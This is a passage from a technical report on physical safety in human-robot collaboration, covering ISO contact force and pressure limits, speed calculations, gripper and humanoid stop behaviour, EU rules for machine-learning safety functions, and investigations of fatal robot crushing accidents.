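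Power and force limiting is suited to work in which people often reach into the robot's space. DGUV says designers should expect people to lean in to watch, step in after a malfunction and pick up falling parts. The last is especially likely with fragile goods, because people tend to grab for a slipping glass. If the robot loses its grip, a person's hand can therefore end up in the path of the arm.

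### Contact limits

Like Thumm and colleagues' shield, the standard distinguishes clamping (quasi-static contact) from brief impact (transient contact). The limits are lower for clamping because the load lasts longer.

Each kind of contact has a force limit and a pressure limit, and the robot must stay within both. The force limit matters most for broad or padded surfaces, which can load deeper tissue without much pressure on the skin, while the pressure limit matters most for edges and corners. The table gives values from DGUV's guidance, which ISO/TS 15066 adopted. Some may have changed in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, so designers should check them against it.

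| Part of the body | Clamping force (N) | Clamping pressure (N/cm²) | Multiplier for a brief impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 190–300 | 2 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 180–190 | 2 |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 | 2 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | 2 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110–130 | None |
| Face | 65 | 110 | None |

A robot may therefore clamp a hand with up to 140 N or strike it with up to 280 N. The head has no higher limit for brief impacts. DGUV advises designers to lay out the workplace so that the robot cannot touch the head, and never to let it touch the eyes or larynx.

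The back of the non-dominant hand has the lowest pressure limit of any point on the hand, 190 N/cm². A force of 140 N exceeds this limit if the contact area is smaller than 0.74 cm². If a broken glass presses on the hand with a rim 10 mm long and 0.3 mm wide, the contact area is 0.03 cm² and the pressure reaches the limit at 5.7 N. Keeping the force below 5.7 N does not rule out injury, because the limit describes pain from pressure and a glass edge also cuts.

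### The pain studies behind the limits

The pressure limits come from experiments at the University of Mainz on 100 volunteers. Researchers pressed a small angular plunger against 29 points on the body until the feeling of pressure turned into pain. The limit for each point is the third quartile of the results, so about three in four volunteers began to feel pain at or below that pressure. If a robot clamps a person's hand at the pressure limit, the person should therefore expect some pain but not an injury.

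The force limits have a weaker basis. DGUV's research institute set them from a review of 180 publications, choosing values below the lowest grade of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to rank injuries. The multiplier of two for brief impacts also comes from the literature, where the reported ratios were at least two and usually higher. DGUV considers both choices conservative. But Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, looked for impact studies that could support such limits, found only a few, and concluded that the literature was not enough.

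DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes later joint work with Fraunhofer IFF that used impact tests to determine force and pressure limits for blunt and partly sharp surfaces. The teams have passed their results to the standards committees for the next revision. Until then, the evidence is better for slow clamping by a small hard part than for a blow from a moving arm.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

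An engineer who knows the force limit still has to decide how fast the arm may move. A simple model treats the hand as a spring of stiffness k. The force peaks when the spring has absorbed all the energy of the relative motion between robot and hand:

½μv² = F² / (2k)

Here v is the speed of the impact and F the peak force. The symbol μ, used earlier for friction, now stands for the reduced mass, which combines the effective mass of the robot, m_R, with that of the hand, m_H:

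μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H)

Setting F to the limit F_max gives the highest permissible speed:

v = F_max / √(μk)

DGUV gives a stiffness of 75 N/mm for the hand, or 75,000 N/m, and the table above gives an impact limit of 280 N. For the robot, take the effective mass of 4.3 kg from the earlier example of an arm carrying a sharp tool. If the hand rests against a table and can't move away, its own mass no longer matters and μ is 4.3 kg:

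v = 280 / √(4.3 × 75,000) = 0.49 m/s

The energy at that speed is about 0.52 joules, slightly above the 0.49 joules that Thumm and colleagues allow when a blunt tool traps a hand.

A free hand moves away as the robot strikes it. DGUV's guidance gives no effective mass for the hand, so 0.6 kg is an assumption here. With that value, the reduced mass is 0.53 kg and the permissible speed rises to 1.4 m/s. This is almost three times the limit for a hand that cannot move away, so a designer has to look for every table edge and shelf where the arm could pin somebody.

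A 10 kg crate in the gripper also lowers the speed limit for a pinned hand, from 0.49 to 0.27 m/s. Padding raises the limit. A pad with a stiffness of 25 N/mm reduces the combined stiffness of pad and hand to a quarter of the hand's alone, which doubles the limit from 0.49 to 0.99 m/s. Soft gripper fingers can provide this padding while also protecting fruit, but they don't help if an unpadded object in the gripper, such as a glass bottle, hits the person instead.

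The formula covers only the first peak. If the hand stays pinned, the motors may keep pushing, so safety functions that monitor force and stop the arm have to keep the lasting force below 140 N. The formula also does not account for pressure, so contact with an edge requires the much lower speed that follows from Thumm and colleagues' energy limits.

### Measuring a contact

Testers check these calculations by having the robot strike or squeeze an instrument in place of a person. The instrument combines a force sensor with a spring as stiff as the body part it represents, and sometimes a layer of rubber that imitates soft tissue. Testers measure pressure during the same contact or a repeat of it. DGUV specifies at least 1,000 readings a second and a filter that removes vibrations above 100 Hz. If the layout keeps the robot away from the head and neck, a single 75 N/mm spring may be enough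 for every test, because it is the stiffest spring used for the rest of the body.

ISO has since developed more detailed test methods in ISO/PAS 5672. Vincent and Dossogne (2021) report in *Testing pressure and force in collaborative robot applications* that the project began with a Danish proposal to expand an annex in the draft of Part 2.

DGUV's method fixes the instrument, even for tests of brief impacts, so that the results are repeatable. A fixed instrument behaves like a pinned hand. In the example above, the 4.3 kg arm at 1 m/s would register 568 N on it, more than twice the impact limit, whereas the formula gives only 199 N for a free hand. The method is therefore conservative for free impacts because it overestimates their force. Anyone comparing two published impact forces needs to know how the tester mounted the instrument. DGUV's research institute has also built a device that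 responds more like a human body.

Under the DGUV guidance, testers may not count any limit on force or speed that isn't a safety function. They have to switch such limits off for the measurement or assume the worst case. So they can't count a learned policy's slow movement near people, even if it always moves slowly there. The same applies to TactileReflex's protection rule, FARM's force control and a control barrier function that runs on an ordinary workstation, even if they work well. To count towards the protection of people, a barrier function would have to run on hardware and software that meet the required performance level.

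### A safe hand and a crushed strawberry

The limit for clamping a hand is 140 N, but in Park and colleagues' simulations an egg or a strawberry typically gave way at 5 or 6 N. A gripper could therefore meet that limit and still ruin either one.

Gripper makers cite the 140 N figure in their claims. Robotiq says that its Hand-E gripper stays within it and is therefore "suitable for collaborative applications". That matters if the gripper traps a finger, but it doesn't show that the gripper can hold a peach without damaging it. Amazon's stowing robot crushed some lightweight boxes with a clamping force of 80 N, which is well below the limit for a hand.

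Evidence that a robot grips gently also doesn't show how hard it could hit a person. FORTE's fingers start each grip at 0.25 N. If they were mounted on the 4.3 kg arm from the measuring example, the arm moving at 1 m/s would hit a pinned hand with over 2,000 times that force. The raspberry might survive the collision undamaged, since the soft fingers would keep holding it.

A designer sets a force limit for strawberries to keep losses low and can raise it if customers tolerate a few bruises. The limits for people, by contrast, apply to each contact, so a robot that exceeds them once in a thousand collisions does not meet them.

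### Hold on or let go

When the robot stops, whether its gripper should hold on or open depends on what is between its fingers, and the control system may not be able to distinguish a flask from part of a person's hand.

The 2025 edition partly addresses this problem with a new safety function called "normal stop", which is for planned halts such as the end of a shift. IBF Solutions explains that the robot should come to rest safely, for example without unintentionally releasing its load. The function is also meant to discourage workers from using the emergency stop as an off switch. It helps protect fragile goods because the robot can slow down gently and keep its grip. Where dropping the load could hurt someone, holding it is now also part of a safety function, and the designer has to show how reliably the gripper does this.

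A planned halt is simpler than an emergency stop because nobody is in danger. In an emergency, the robot must stop all hazardous functions, and whether gripping is one of them depends on the situation. Gripping is hazardous when the gripper has closed on a finger, but so is releasing an object above someone's foot. A 5 kg glass bottle that falls one metre lands with 49 joules of energy, while the pinned hand in the earlier example reached its limit at about half a joule.

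For most fragile objects, holding on is the better default. A gripper that handles a plastic cup or a strawberry squeezes with a few newtons at most, which does little harm to a trapped finger. With a coefficient of friction of 0.5, a two-finger gripper would have to carry about 14 kg before it needed 140 N of grip force. A narrow fingertip could reach the pressure limit at a lower force, so the designer should round and widen the fingers. But holding on is the better default only if a safety function limits the gripper's force. Otherwise, a fault could drive the motor to full power and injure a trapped finger, even if the normal grip is only 2 N.

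The gripper should also hold on when the power fails. A spring or a self-locking gear can do this, but it will hold a trapped finger as firmly as a flask. DGUV requires that a trapped person always have a way to get free. It gives the example of a switch that releases the brakes in the arm's joints. This helps someone pinned against a table by the arm, but an unsupported arm may sag when its brakes release, and the switch doesn't open the gripper. A robot that holds glass would need a separate gripper release within reach of a person with one hand caught, and ideally a padded tray below to catch whatever falls.

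Touch sensors might one day distinguish a finger from a flask, allowing the robot to respond correctly to each. Until a designer can show that such a sensor meets the required performance level, it can assist, but a trapped person's safety can't depend on it.

### Robots that fall when the power is cut

Cutting the power reliably stops an ordinary industrial arm because its brakes then lock the joints, but it makes a two-legged humanoid robot fall over. If a 60 kg humanoid's centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 470 joules. If 1 per cent of this reached a hand pinned on the floor, it would be nine times the energy limit worked out above.

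A safe stop for a humanoid therefore has to be a movement, such as crouching or sitting down, and it needs power, working sensors and a balance controller throughout. If the robot is carrying a jug, it also has to keep its grip. People's safety depends partly on the balance controller, and many developers now train these controllers as neural networks, which makes it hard to demonstrate a performance level.

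ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves about, and the rules for driverless trucks exclude self-balancing robots. BSI, the British standards body, gave these gaps as a reason for a new standard. Work on the new standard began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, which supplies robot components and takes part in the working group.

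In June 2026, the new standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft out for consultation among committee members, with further drafts and votes to come. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or balance on wheels. Part 1 covers the robot alone, and ISO plans a separate Part 2 for complete applications, which would include the gripper and workpiece. The draft excludes robots whose travel a human operator fully controls. Like ISO 10218-2, it also excludes hazards from loads such as acids.

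Robots used in homes fall under a different standard, ISO 13482 for service robots. Its revised edition, which was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026, takes account of physical contact between robots and people.

Companies are not waiting for these documents. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside fences within 18 months and judges the standards far from ready. The article cites Erikk Cass of iMerit, which supplies training data, who argues that a robot that has to rely on collision avoidance has already made a bad decision. That may be true, but robots still need contact limits, which exist because designers assume that some of those earlier decisions will be wrong.

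### The Figure AI lawsuit

On 21 November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in Northern California. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he alleges Figure dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. He also says the company rejected several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

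Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* reports the complaint's central technical claim, that the company's Figure 02 robot produced more than enough force in testing to fracture a human skull. The complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that struck a refrigerator. Gruendel says he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and a senior engineer, Kyle Edelberg. KM Journal reports that Figure calls the allegations false and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. The court does not appear to have ruled on the claims by early December 2026.

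The claim about force is plausible for a machine of that size, but a force measurement is hard to interpret on its own. As the earlier example showed, the same arm at the same speed can register nearly three times as much force on a fixed instrument as it would exert on a hand free to move. To judge the claim, an outside engineer would need to know the speed, which part of the robot struck, what instrument was used and how it was mounted, and whether a safety function could have prevented that speed in normal use.

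The force that fractures a skull is also far above the limit in the industrial standard. That limit is 130 N for the forehead, with no extra allowance for a brief impact. DGUV lists the forehead's stiffness as 150 N/mm. At that stiffness, if the head can't move away, an arm with an effective mass of 4.3 kg reaches the limit at 0.16 m/s, slower than most people move a cup across a table. In a factory, a designer can restrict the arm's movement to keep it away from heads. A humanoid in a home works at head height among people who sit, bend down and lie on the floor, and ISO 10218-2 excludes consumer products. Figure still intends its robots for homes, and according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), Adcock is promising robots that can work for hours in homes they have never seen.

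## EU law on safety functions that use machine learning

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive as the main EU law on robot safety. Unlike the directive, it has special rules for safety functions that use machine learning. Amendments in July 2026 did not change the starting date. Position papers had called for a delay to the cybersecurity requirements, but in April 2026 the Commission foresaw no delay, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

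The law applies to companies that build robots for their own use as well as those that sell them. Any stowing robot that Amazon builds for itself and first starts up in Hamburg after that date must therefore comply. Machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories is exempt. This exemption probably covers most of the experimental grippers described so far.

### When an outside body must assess a robot

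The Regulation ties safety functions to the risk of injury, much as machine safety engineers do. A controller that only keeps peaches from bruising therefore does not perform a safety function.

For most machinery, the manufacturer checks the product against the law's safety requirements (the conformity assessment) and then affixes the CE marking. Annex I lists the exceptions. Two entries in its Part A cover safety components that perform safety functions by machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machinery with such systems built in. A notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state, must assess both. It can examine the design, approve the manufacturer's quality system or check each machine. If the learned system is built into a robot, the notified body assesses only that system.

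The European Union justifies this treatment in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose, by citing the systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data.

The rules for Part B of the list are less strict. Part B includes devices that detect the presence of people, such as laser scanners. Their manufacturers may do the assessment alone only if they follow harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. A product built to these European standards is legally presumed to conform.

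The machine must meet the requirements in Annex III whoever assesses it, and several of these matter for grippers. A fault in the control system must not lead to a hazard. Where a falling object could hurt someone, the gripper must not drop it, even if the power fails. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at any time. Their software-based safety systems must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. A robot that made 500 grips an hour, 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, would have records of 2.4 million grips.

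### One fruit-packing robot, three designs

Suppose a robot works beside people, packing fruit that ranges from peaches to 10 kg watermelons. In the most conventional design, a learned policy moves the fruit, and a laser scanner stops the arm when somebody comes near. A mistake by the policy may bruise a peach, but the scanner still stops the arm. The policy is therefore not a safety function, and the manufacturer can assess the robot without a notified body.

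This conclusion holds only if the scanner can stop the arm even at full speed, whatever the policy commands. It also depends on the fruit, because a falling watermelon could injure someone. If people can get under the gripper, holding a watermelon may be a safety function even though holding a peach isn't.

The manufacturer could instead replace the scanner with cameras and a neural network that detects people and stops the arm. This network performs a safety function, because the arm keeps moving if it fails to detect someone. The only doubt is whether the network is "self-evolving", which affects who has to assess it.

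A more ambitious design has a network that uses readings from touch sensors in the gripper to classify the held object as fruit or a human finger. With a coefficient of friction of 0.5, each gripper finger must press with 148 N to lift a 10 kg watermelon with an upward acceleration of 5 m/s². This exceeds the 140 N contact limit for clamping a hand. A conventional limiter therefore keeps the grip at or below 100 N until the network classifies the object as fruit.

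This network also performs a safety function, because misclassifying a finger as fruit would allow the robot to use full force. If the robot packed only peaches, the limiter could always keep the force at a harmless level, and the network would no longer protect anyone. The network's classification therefore depends on what else protects people's fingers, and the manufacturer has to establish this in the risk assessment.

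It is also unclear which requirement the touch system could satisfy. Annex III says protective devices must keep people from reaching parts that are in motion, but a touch sensor responds only after the gripper has reached the person's finger. The manufacturer would probably have to argue instead that the gripper's design prevents dangerous contact, which Annex III also allows.

### Does a frozen network count as self-evolving?

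Most neural networks in products are trained before sale and then stay fixed. The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, so it is unclear whether these networks count as self-evolving.

On a narrow reading, the rules on outside assessment don't cover a fixed network, because it no longer changes its own behaviour. One recital supports this reading by excluding software "incapable of learning or evolving" from those rules. Another recital describes machines that learn new actions while working.

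The broad reading, under which Part A also covers networks that no longer learn in use, relies on the rest of the same exclusion. That text describes software programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, which is a poor description of a network trained on examples. Two of the reasons for outside assessment, dependence on data and opacity, also apply to frozen networks. Annex III already forbids changes during a machine's learning phase that could lead to a hazard, so if Part A covered only safety functions that keep learning in use, it would apply to few products that a company could lawfully sell.

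*Q&A report machinery webinar* (2024), from the European standards body CEN, suggests that a system should count as self-evolving if nobody can predict how it will react. This favours the broad reading, but the test is unclear. A frozen network normally gives the same output for the same input, yet its developers may be unable to predict its output for an input they have never tried. Intertek, a testing company, also argues for the broad reading, which would bring such companies more work.

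The Commission's guide to the Regulation should help, but the relevant chapter is late. The European Commission's *Machinery Regulation Editorial Group* (2025) describes a subgroup of 41 members working on AI safety functions, with drafts due in January 2026. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that by 11 November 2026 the Commission had released four chapters on other subjects, but the editors had not fully agreed on the AI chapter. The guide will not be binding, so a court could disagree with it.

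The narrow reading fits the word "self-evolving" better than the broad one but fits the law's stated purpose less well. The choice matters most when the robot's manufacturer builds the network into the machine, because on the narrow reading a frozen network might then not need outside assessment. The same network in a camera system sold separately would probably need assessment by a notified body on either reading, because the system detects people and existing harmonised standards only partly cover the new AI requirements. Until the question is settled, involving a notified body is the safer course for the camera and touch systems.

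Retraining raises a similar problem. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties and must arrange a new assessment. An unplanned change counts if it increases a risk and requires adding protective devices and altering the safety control system. Suppose a customer retrains the touch network and it then detects fingers less reliably. The robot is more dangerous, but the change may fall outside the definition if the only remedy needed is to retrain the network again.

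### The AI Act since July 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. These duties were due to apply directly to machinery, alongside the Machinery Regulation, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this from 27 July 2026.

Only a few articles of the AI Act now apply directly to high-risk systems in machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, on subjects such as risk management, training data, human oversight and serious incident reporting. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, a learned safety function in a machine has to meet the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements but not the AI Act's detailed ones.

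The change for machinery means that manufacturers will not, in principle, need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standardisation, reports that the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

A safety component in a machine counts as high-risk only if the machine needs a third-party conformity assessment. It is unclear whether a robot with a built-in frozen network needs one. If it doesn't, the network probably isn't high-risk, and the requirements due by 2028 would not apply to it.

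The AI Act's definition of "safety component" refers to the "health and safety of persons or property". The 2026 amendments kept that phrase and added that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to that health and safety. A policy that can crush peaches is probably not a safety component for that reason alone, though a lawyer might argue that it is because peaches are property. The same amendments exclude systems used only for automation or quality control that does not concern safety, and the Machinery Regulation's definition of a safety function, which is tied to injury, still determines whether Part A applies. But the AI Act's wording makes it easier to confuse item damage with injury.

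### Standards and methods for a learned safety function

A manufacturer that uses a learned safety function needs a way to justify it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts uses of AI by their influence on safety. At usage level D, AI has no effect on a safety function because engineers have separated the two. At level C, AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by moving the arm towards people more often, which makes the scanner stop it more often. At level A1, AI can make decisions within the safety function. The policy that moves fruit would be at level C or D, and the camera and touch systems would be at A1.

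TR 5469 also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II unless engineers add other methods, such as extra testing and monitoring. For Class III, nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods. A small decision tree that an engineer can check line by line might be in Class I. A deep network that processes touch images would be in Class II at best, and its manufacturer would have to show that the added methods are enough.

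TR 5469 describes methods without setting requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements and to add guidance and examples.

IEC TS 62998 covers sensors that protect people, particularly new types without a suitable product standard. It addresses what the sensor can detect, how dependably it does so, and how its surroundings affect it. These factors matter because a camera system with flawless electronics can still overlook a person in a dark coat. Relevant conditions might include glare and crouching workers for the camera system, and wet gloves and a worn gel surface for the touch system.

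AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), developed at the University of York, is a method for building an assurance case for a learned component. In the first of its six stages, the team defines the component's role in the safety of the whole system. In the second, it turns that role into measurable requirements for the network. In the remaining four, it justifies the data, the training, the verification and the installation in the real machine. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. If the team finds during verification that the network fails on small hands, for example, it may have to collect more data.

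These documents are not harmonised standards, so following them gives no presumption of conformity with the Machinery Regulation. They can still help a manufacturer prepare an argument for a notified body to examine.

### An assurance case for the touch system

The main claim for the touch system might be that the fruit-packing robot's gripper clamps a hand with more than 140 N of force less than once in a million hours when trained adults work beside it. The manufacturer would have to justify this target in the risk assessment. The target limits how often harmful events happen, so it is not a performance level. The following claims would support the main claim.

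| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The limiter keeps the grip at or below 100 N until the network reports fruit | A design that meets performance level d; force-gauge tests with deliberate faults |
| The network mistakes at most one trapped finger in 1,000 for fruit | Tests on hands that the developers did not use in training |
| A frozen, dead or drifting sensor does not produce a report of fruit | Tests with each fault; an automatic sensor check before every grip |
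| A hand gets caught at most once in 1,000 hours | Records from similar packing stations |
| A trapped person can get free | Trials of a release switch within reach of the other hand |
| The evidence still applies after an update | A log of software versions; new tests after retraining |

If a hand gets caught once in 1,000 hours and the network misses one such case in 1,000, the full force reaches a hand about once in a million hours. Showing that miss rate at 95 per cent confidence takes 2,995 independent tests without a miss. Volunteers can safely use their own hands in these tests if the network decides while the grip is still at 5 N.

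The main weakness is that the tested hands may not represent the hands that get caught. Thirty grips on each of 100 volunteers would give 3,000 results, but results from the same volunteer would not be independent. Even if the network never missed, the test would show only that it consistently fails on no more than about 3 per cent of people's hands. Gloves could cause a similar problem. If 2 per cent of trapped hands were in thick, wet gloves and the network missed one in ten of those, its overall miss rate would be one in 500, twice the permitted rate, even if it recognised every other hand.

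Monitoring the robot in use would reveal such a problem only slowly, because nearly all the records would concern fruit. The robot makes 2.4 million grips a year over 4,800 hours of operation, and at the assumed rate it would catch about five hands in that time.

A separate safeguard would strengthen the case more than further tests of the same network. For example, the robot could allow more than 100 N only when a conventional scanner detects nobody within reach of the gripper. But if the scanner is reliable enough, the robot hardly needs the touch network for safety.

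### Whether to allow learning in safety functions

The main argument for keeping learning out of safety functions is that conventional devices are easier to justify. Engineers understand how the parts of a limiter or scanner fail, but nobody can list all the inputs that might mislead a network. The Machinery Regulation also requires manufacturers to remove hazards through design, where possible, before they add protective devices. The fruit-packing robot could support watermelons from below on a cradle, so that its fingers only steadied them and never needed more than 100 N. If the robot then mistook a person's finger for fruit, it would no longer apply a dangerous force.

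The argument for allowing machine learning in safety functions is that simple sensors often cannot tell a hand from a load. A light curtain responds to anything that blocks its beams, and a force sensor can give the same reading for a melon and a wrist. Some table saws use an electrical signal to tell a finger from dry wood, but watery fruit is electrically much more like a finger. A robot with only such sensors may have to either stop for every melon or ignore hands wherever melons pass. Frequent needless stops also tempt workers to bypass the protection.

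The evidence a network needs depends largely on what it can change. If it can only add stops to those of a complete conventional system, people still have that system's protection when the network misses a detection. The designer still has to check that an unnecessary stop does not make the robot drop something on someone. The touch network can remove a restriction, so its errors can expose people to a force that the limiter would have prevented. That use needs much stronger evidence, and a manufacturer should first show that a different gripper would not solve the problem.

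The case for using machine learning in a safety function is strongest where neither a fence nor a low force limit is practical. One example is a robot that holds a heavy sheet of glass while a worker guides the sheet into a frame. The worker's hands have to be near the gripper, the grip has to be strong, and dropping the glass could injure the worker as badly as squeezing a finger in the gripper.

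## Robots that crushed or gripped people

In November 2023 an industrial robot killed a man at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong County, in southern South Korea. Headlines blamed the robot for mistaking him for a box, but two days later the police gave a different account, in which a better box detector would have made no difference. If the headlines were right, better sensing might have saved him, perhaps with a network like the one that tells a finger from fruit.

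### The pepper-packing plant in Goseong

The plant packs bell peppers and other vegetables for export, and two robots lift the full boxes onto pallets. The victim, a man in his 40s, worked for an industrial robot installer, which had sent him to check whether one of the robots was working properly. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*, he was checking the robot's sensor at about 7.45 pm on 7 November when the gripper crushed his face and chest.

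The AP story in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) puts the death on Tuesday, which was 7 November. Some accounts give the date as 8 November, which comes from the caption of a fire department photograph printed with the story.

The police at first believed that the sensor had recognised the man as a box and that the gripper had then picked him up. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) carried a similar account from the Yonhap news agency. On 9 November two police officials gave AP a different account, which The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023) reports at length. Kang Jin-gi, the head of investigations at the local station, said the machine "wasn't an advanced, artificial intelligence-powered robot" and simply moved boxes onto pallets. The other official, who spoke anonymously, said security video showed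 the man holding a box near the robot, and that this had probably triggered the robot. The official called it "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box".

The later account is better supported because it draws on the video. If the man was carrying a box, the sensor detected it correctly, and a more accurate sensor would not have prevented the death because it would have triggered the robot too. Holding up a box is an obvious way to test such a sensor, but nobody has established that he was doing so.

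The published accounts do not identify the sensor. Many packing lines use a light beam across the conveyor, which detects only that something has blocked it. Such a sensor would give the same signal for a box on the belt, a box in someone's hands or a person alone, so the signal could have been the same under either police account. In either case, the robot needed a separate safety function to detect people, such as a scanner that stops the arm regardless of the box sensor's signal.

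It is also unclear whether the robot had a fence or a switch on its gate, and whether it was running automatically. ISO 10218 provides for an enabling switch that a worker holds down when close to a live robot. A man with a box in his hands could hardly have done that, so the robot was probably running automatically, or somebody had disabled the enabling switch.

Touch sensors in the gripper might not have saved him. If a gripper holds a 10 kg box from two sides and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, each side has to press with at least 98 N, while the clamping limit for a face is 65 N. A force threshold high enough for normal work would therefore have allowed a harmful squeeze. AP also reports that the machine pressed the man against a conveyor belt, so much of the force may have come from the arm. Sensors in the arm's joints could have detected force that sensors in the fingers might have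 missed.

The police told AP that early evidence pointed more to human error than to a machine fault, but they were still examining whether the robot was defective or badly designed. No outcome of the investigation appears to be public as of early December 2026.

Even a published outcome might not have shown which safeguard was missing. AP compares the Goseong death with one at a milk factory in Pyeongtaek in 2022, where a robot beside a conveyor belt crushed a worker. The Asia Business Daily's *Maeil Dairies Cleared of Serious Accident Charges* reports that in January 2025 prosecutors found too little evidence to charge the company's chief executive and attributed the accident to the worker's negligence. The decision settles a question of criminal liability, but an engineer would still want to know why the robot could move while the worker was within reach.

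### A restart with a man still inside

Almost three years after the first death, another robot killed a man in the same county. The victim, also in his 40s, worked for a contractor at a plant owned by Ottogi SF, an affiliate of the food company Ottogi. On 21 September 2026, a robotic palletiser developed a problem while workers were testing it on goods for export. NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026) describes the accident based on the company's stock-market disclosure. Two workers went in to check the machine. One came out, assumed the other had left too, and pressed the reset button. The arm started and crushed the second man against a pallet. He had surgery for a fracture of the lower spine, developed sepsis and kidney failure, and died on 25 September.

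Accounts differ on what he was doing. *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026) says he had stayed behind to tidy the goods on the pallet. 서울신문's *로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져* (2026) says he was under the robot, inspecting it, and that the arm pinned him to the floor. All three accounts say the robot was restarted because nobody realised he was still inside.

The missing safeguard is clearer here than in the 2023 case. South Korea's labour ministry found that nobody had carried out lockout and tagout, according to KNN's *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황* (2026). Under this procedure, each person who enters puts a personal padlock and name tag on the machine's power switch and keeps the key, so nobody has to remember or guess who is inside. If two people enter and one comes out and removes their lock, the other lock still holds the switch off, and the reset button does nothing.

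The ministry also found that the man's normal job was driving a forklift, not maintaining robots. At the end of September, investigators were still looking into why he was checking one and whether a supervisor was present. They are also considering charges under the law on serious accidents that prosecutors had applied to the dairy.

A sensor that detects people could have been a second safeguard, blocking the reset while anyone was in the cell. A false alarm would only delay the restart, but the sensor would have to cover every place where a person might be. A laser scanner that sweeps a single plane just above the floor could miss someone standing on a pallet, and the arm could block an overhead camera's view of someone beneath it. The cameras that a robot uses to find its next box may not cover those places at all.

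Touch sensing alone would have stopped the robot too late. Given the stopping times used earlier to calculate separation distances, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels another 25 cm after it first touches someone, about the depth of a man's chest. At 0.25 m/s, it travels about 3 cm. Touch sensing can therefore help someone caught in a narrow gap if the robot also moves slowly when it first starts after a reset.

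### A sensor adjustment in a US robot cell

On 29 March 2018 a 63-year-old employee in the United States entered a robot cell to find the fault in a sensor and adjust it. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, reproduces the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) summary. After adjusting the sensor, the employee asked the operator to restart the equipment. Its three robots completed two cycles without trouble while the employee watched. During the third cycle the employee entered one robot's area. The arm came down and pushed the employee's head onto a jig, a frame that holds parts in position, and a probe on the jig pierced the skull.

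In the Ottogi case a colleague thought the cell was empty, but the US employee had asked for the restart. Lockout would have protected the employee during the adjustment but not during the check that followed, because the sensor could only be checked with the robots running. The employee could have checked it safely from behind a guard, or inside the cell with the robots at reduced speed and an enabling switch in hand.

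The OSHA summary does not explain why the employee went in, whether the area had a gate or light curtain, or what the sensor measured. There may have been no guard, somebody may have bypassed it, or the employee may already have been on the robot's side of it. In any of these cases, a working safety function that detected people would have stopped the arm before contact if it covered the place where the employee stood.

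Limiting the arm's force would have been a weak substitute because the probe concentrates force on a small area. If the probe's tip were 3 mm across, it would reach the lowest pressure limit for the skull and forehead, 110 N/cm², at about 8 N. An arm that stopped only at the force limit of 130 N would press the head onto the probe with about 16 times that force.

Experiments can measure how much automatic stopping reduces such injuries. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes tests at the German Aerospace Center in which a lightweight robot arm struck lamb tissue and artificial skin with sharp tools such as knives and screwdrivers. Researchers ran the arm with and without force detection that triggered a stop. Without it, the tools went deep into the soft tissue. Repeating the comparison with the arm and jig from the US cell would show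 whether force sensing could have saved the employee's life.

In a similar but more recent fatal accident in Japan, a transfer robot trapped an agency worker against a jig on a welding line in Shizuoka prefecture in June 2025. The worker had leaned between the two to check the equipment, and died in January 2026, according to 静岡労働局's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026), the regional labour bureau's list of fatal accidents.

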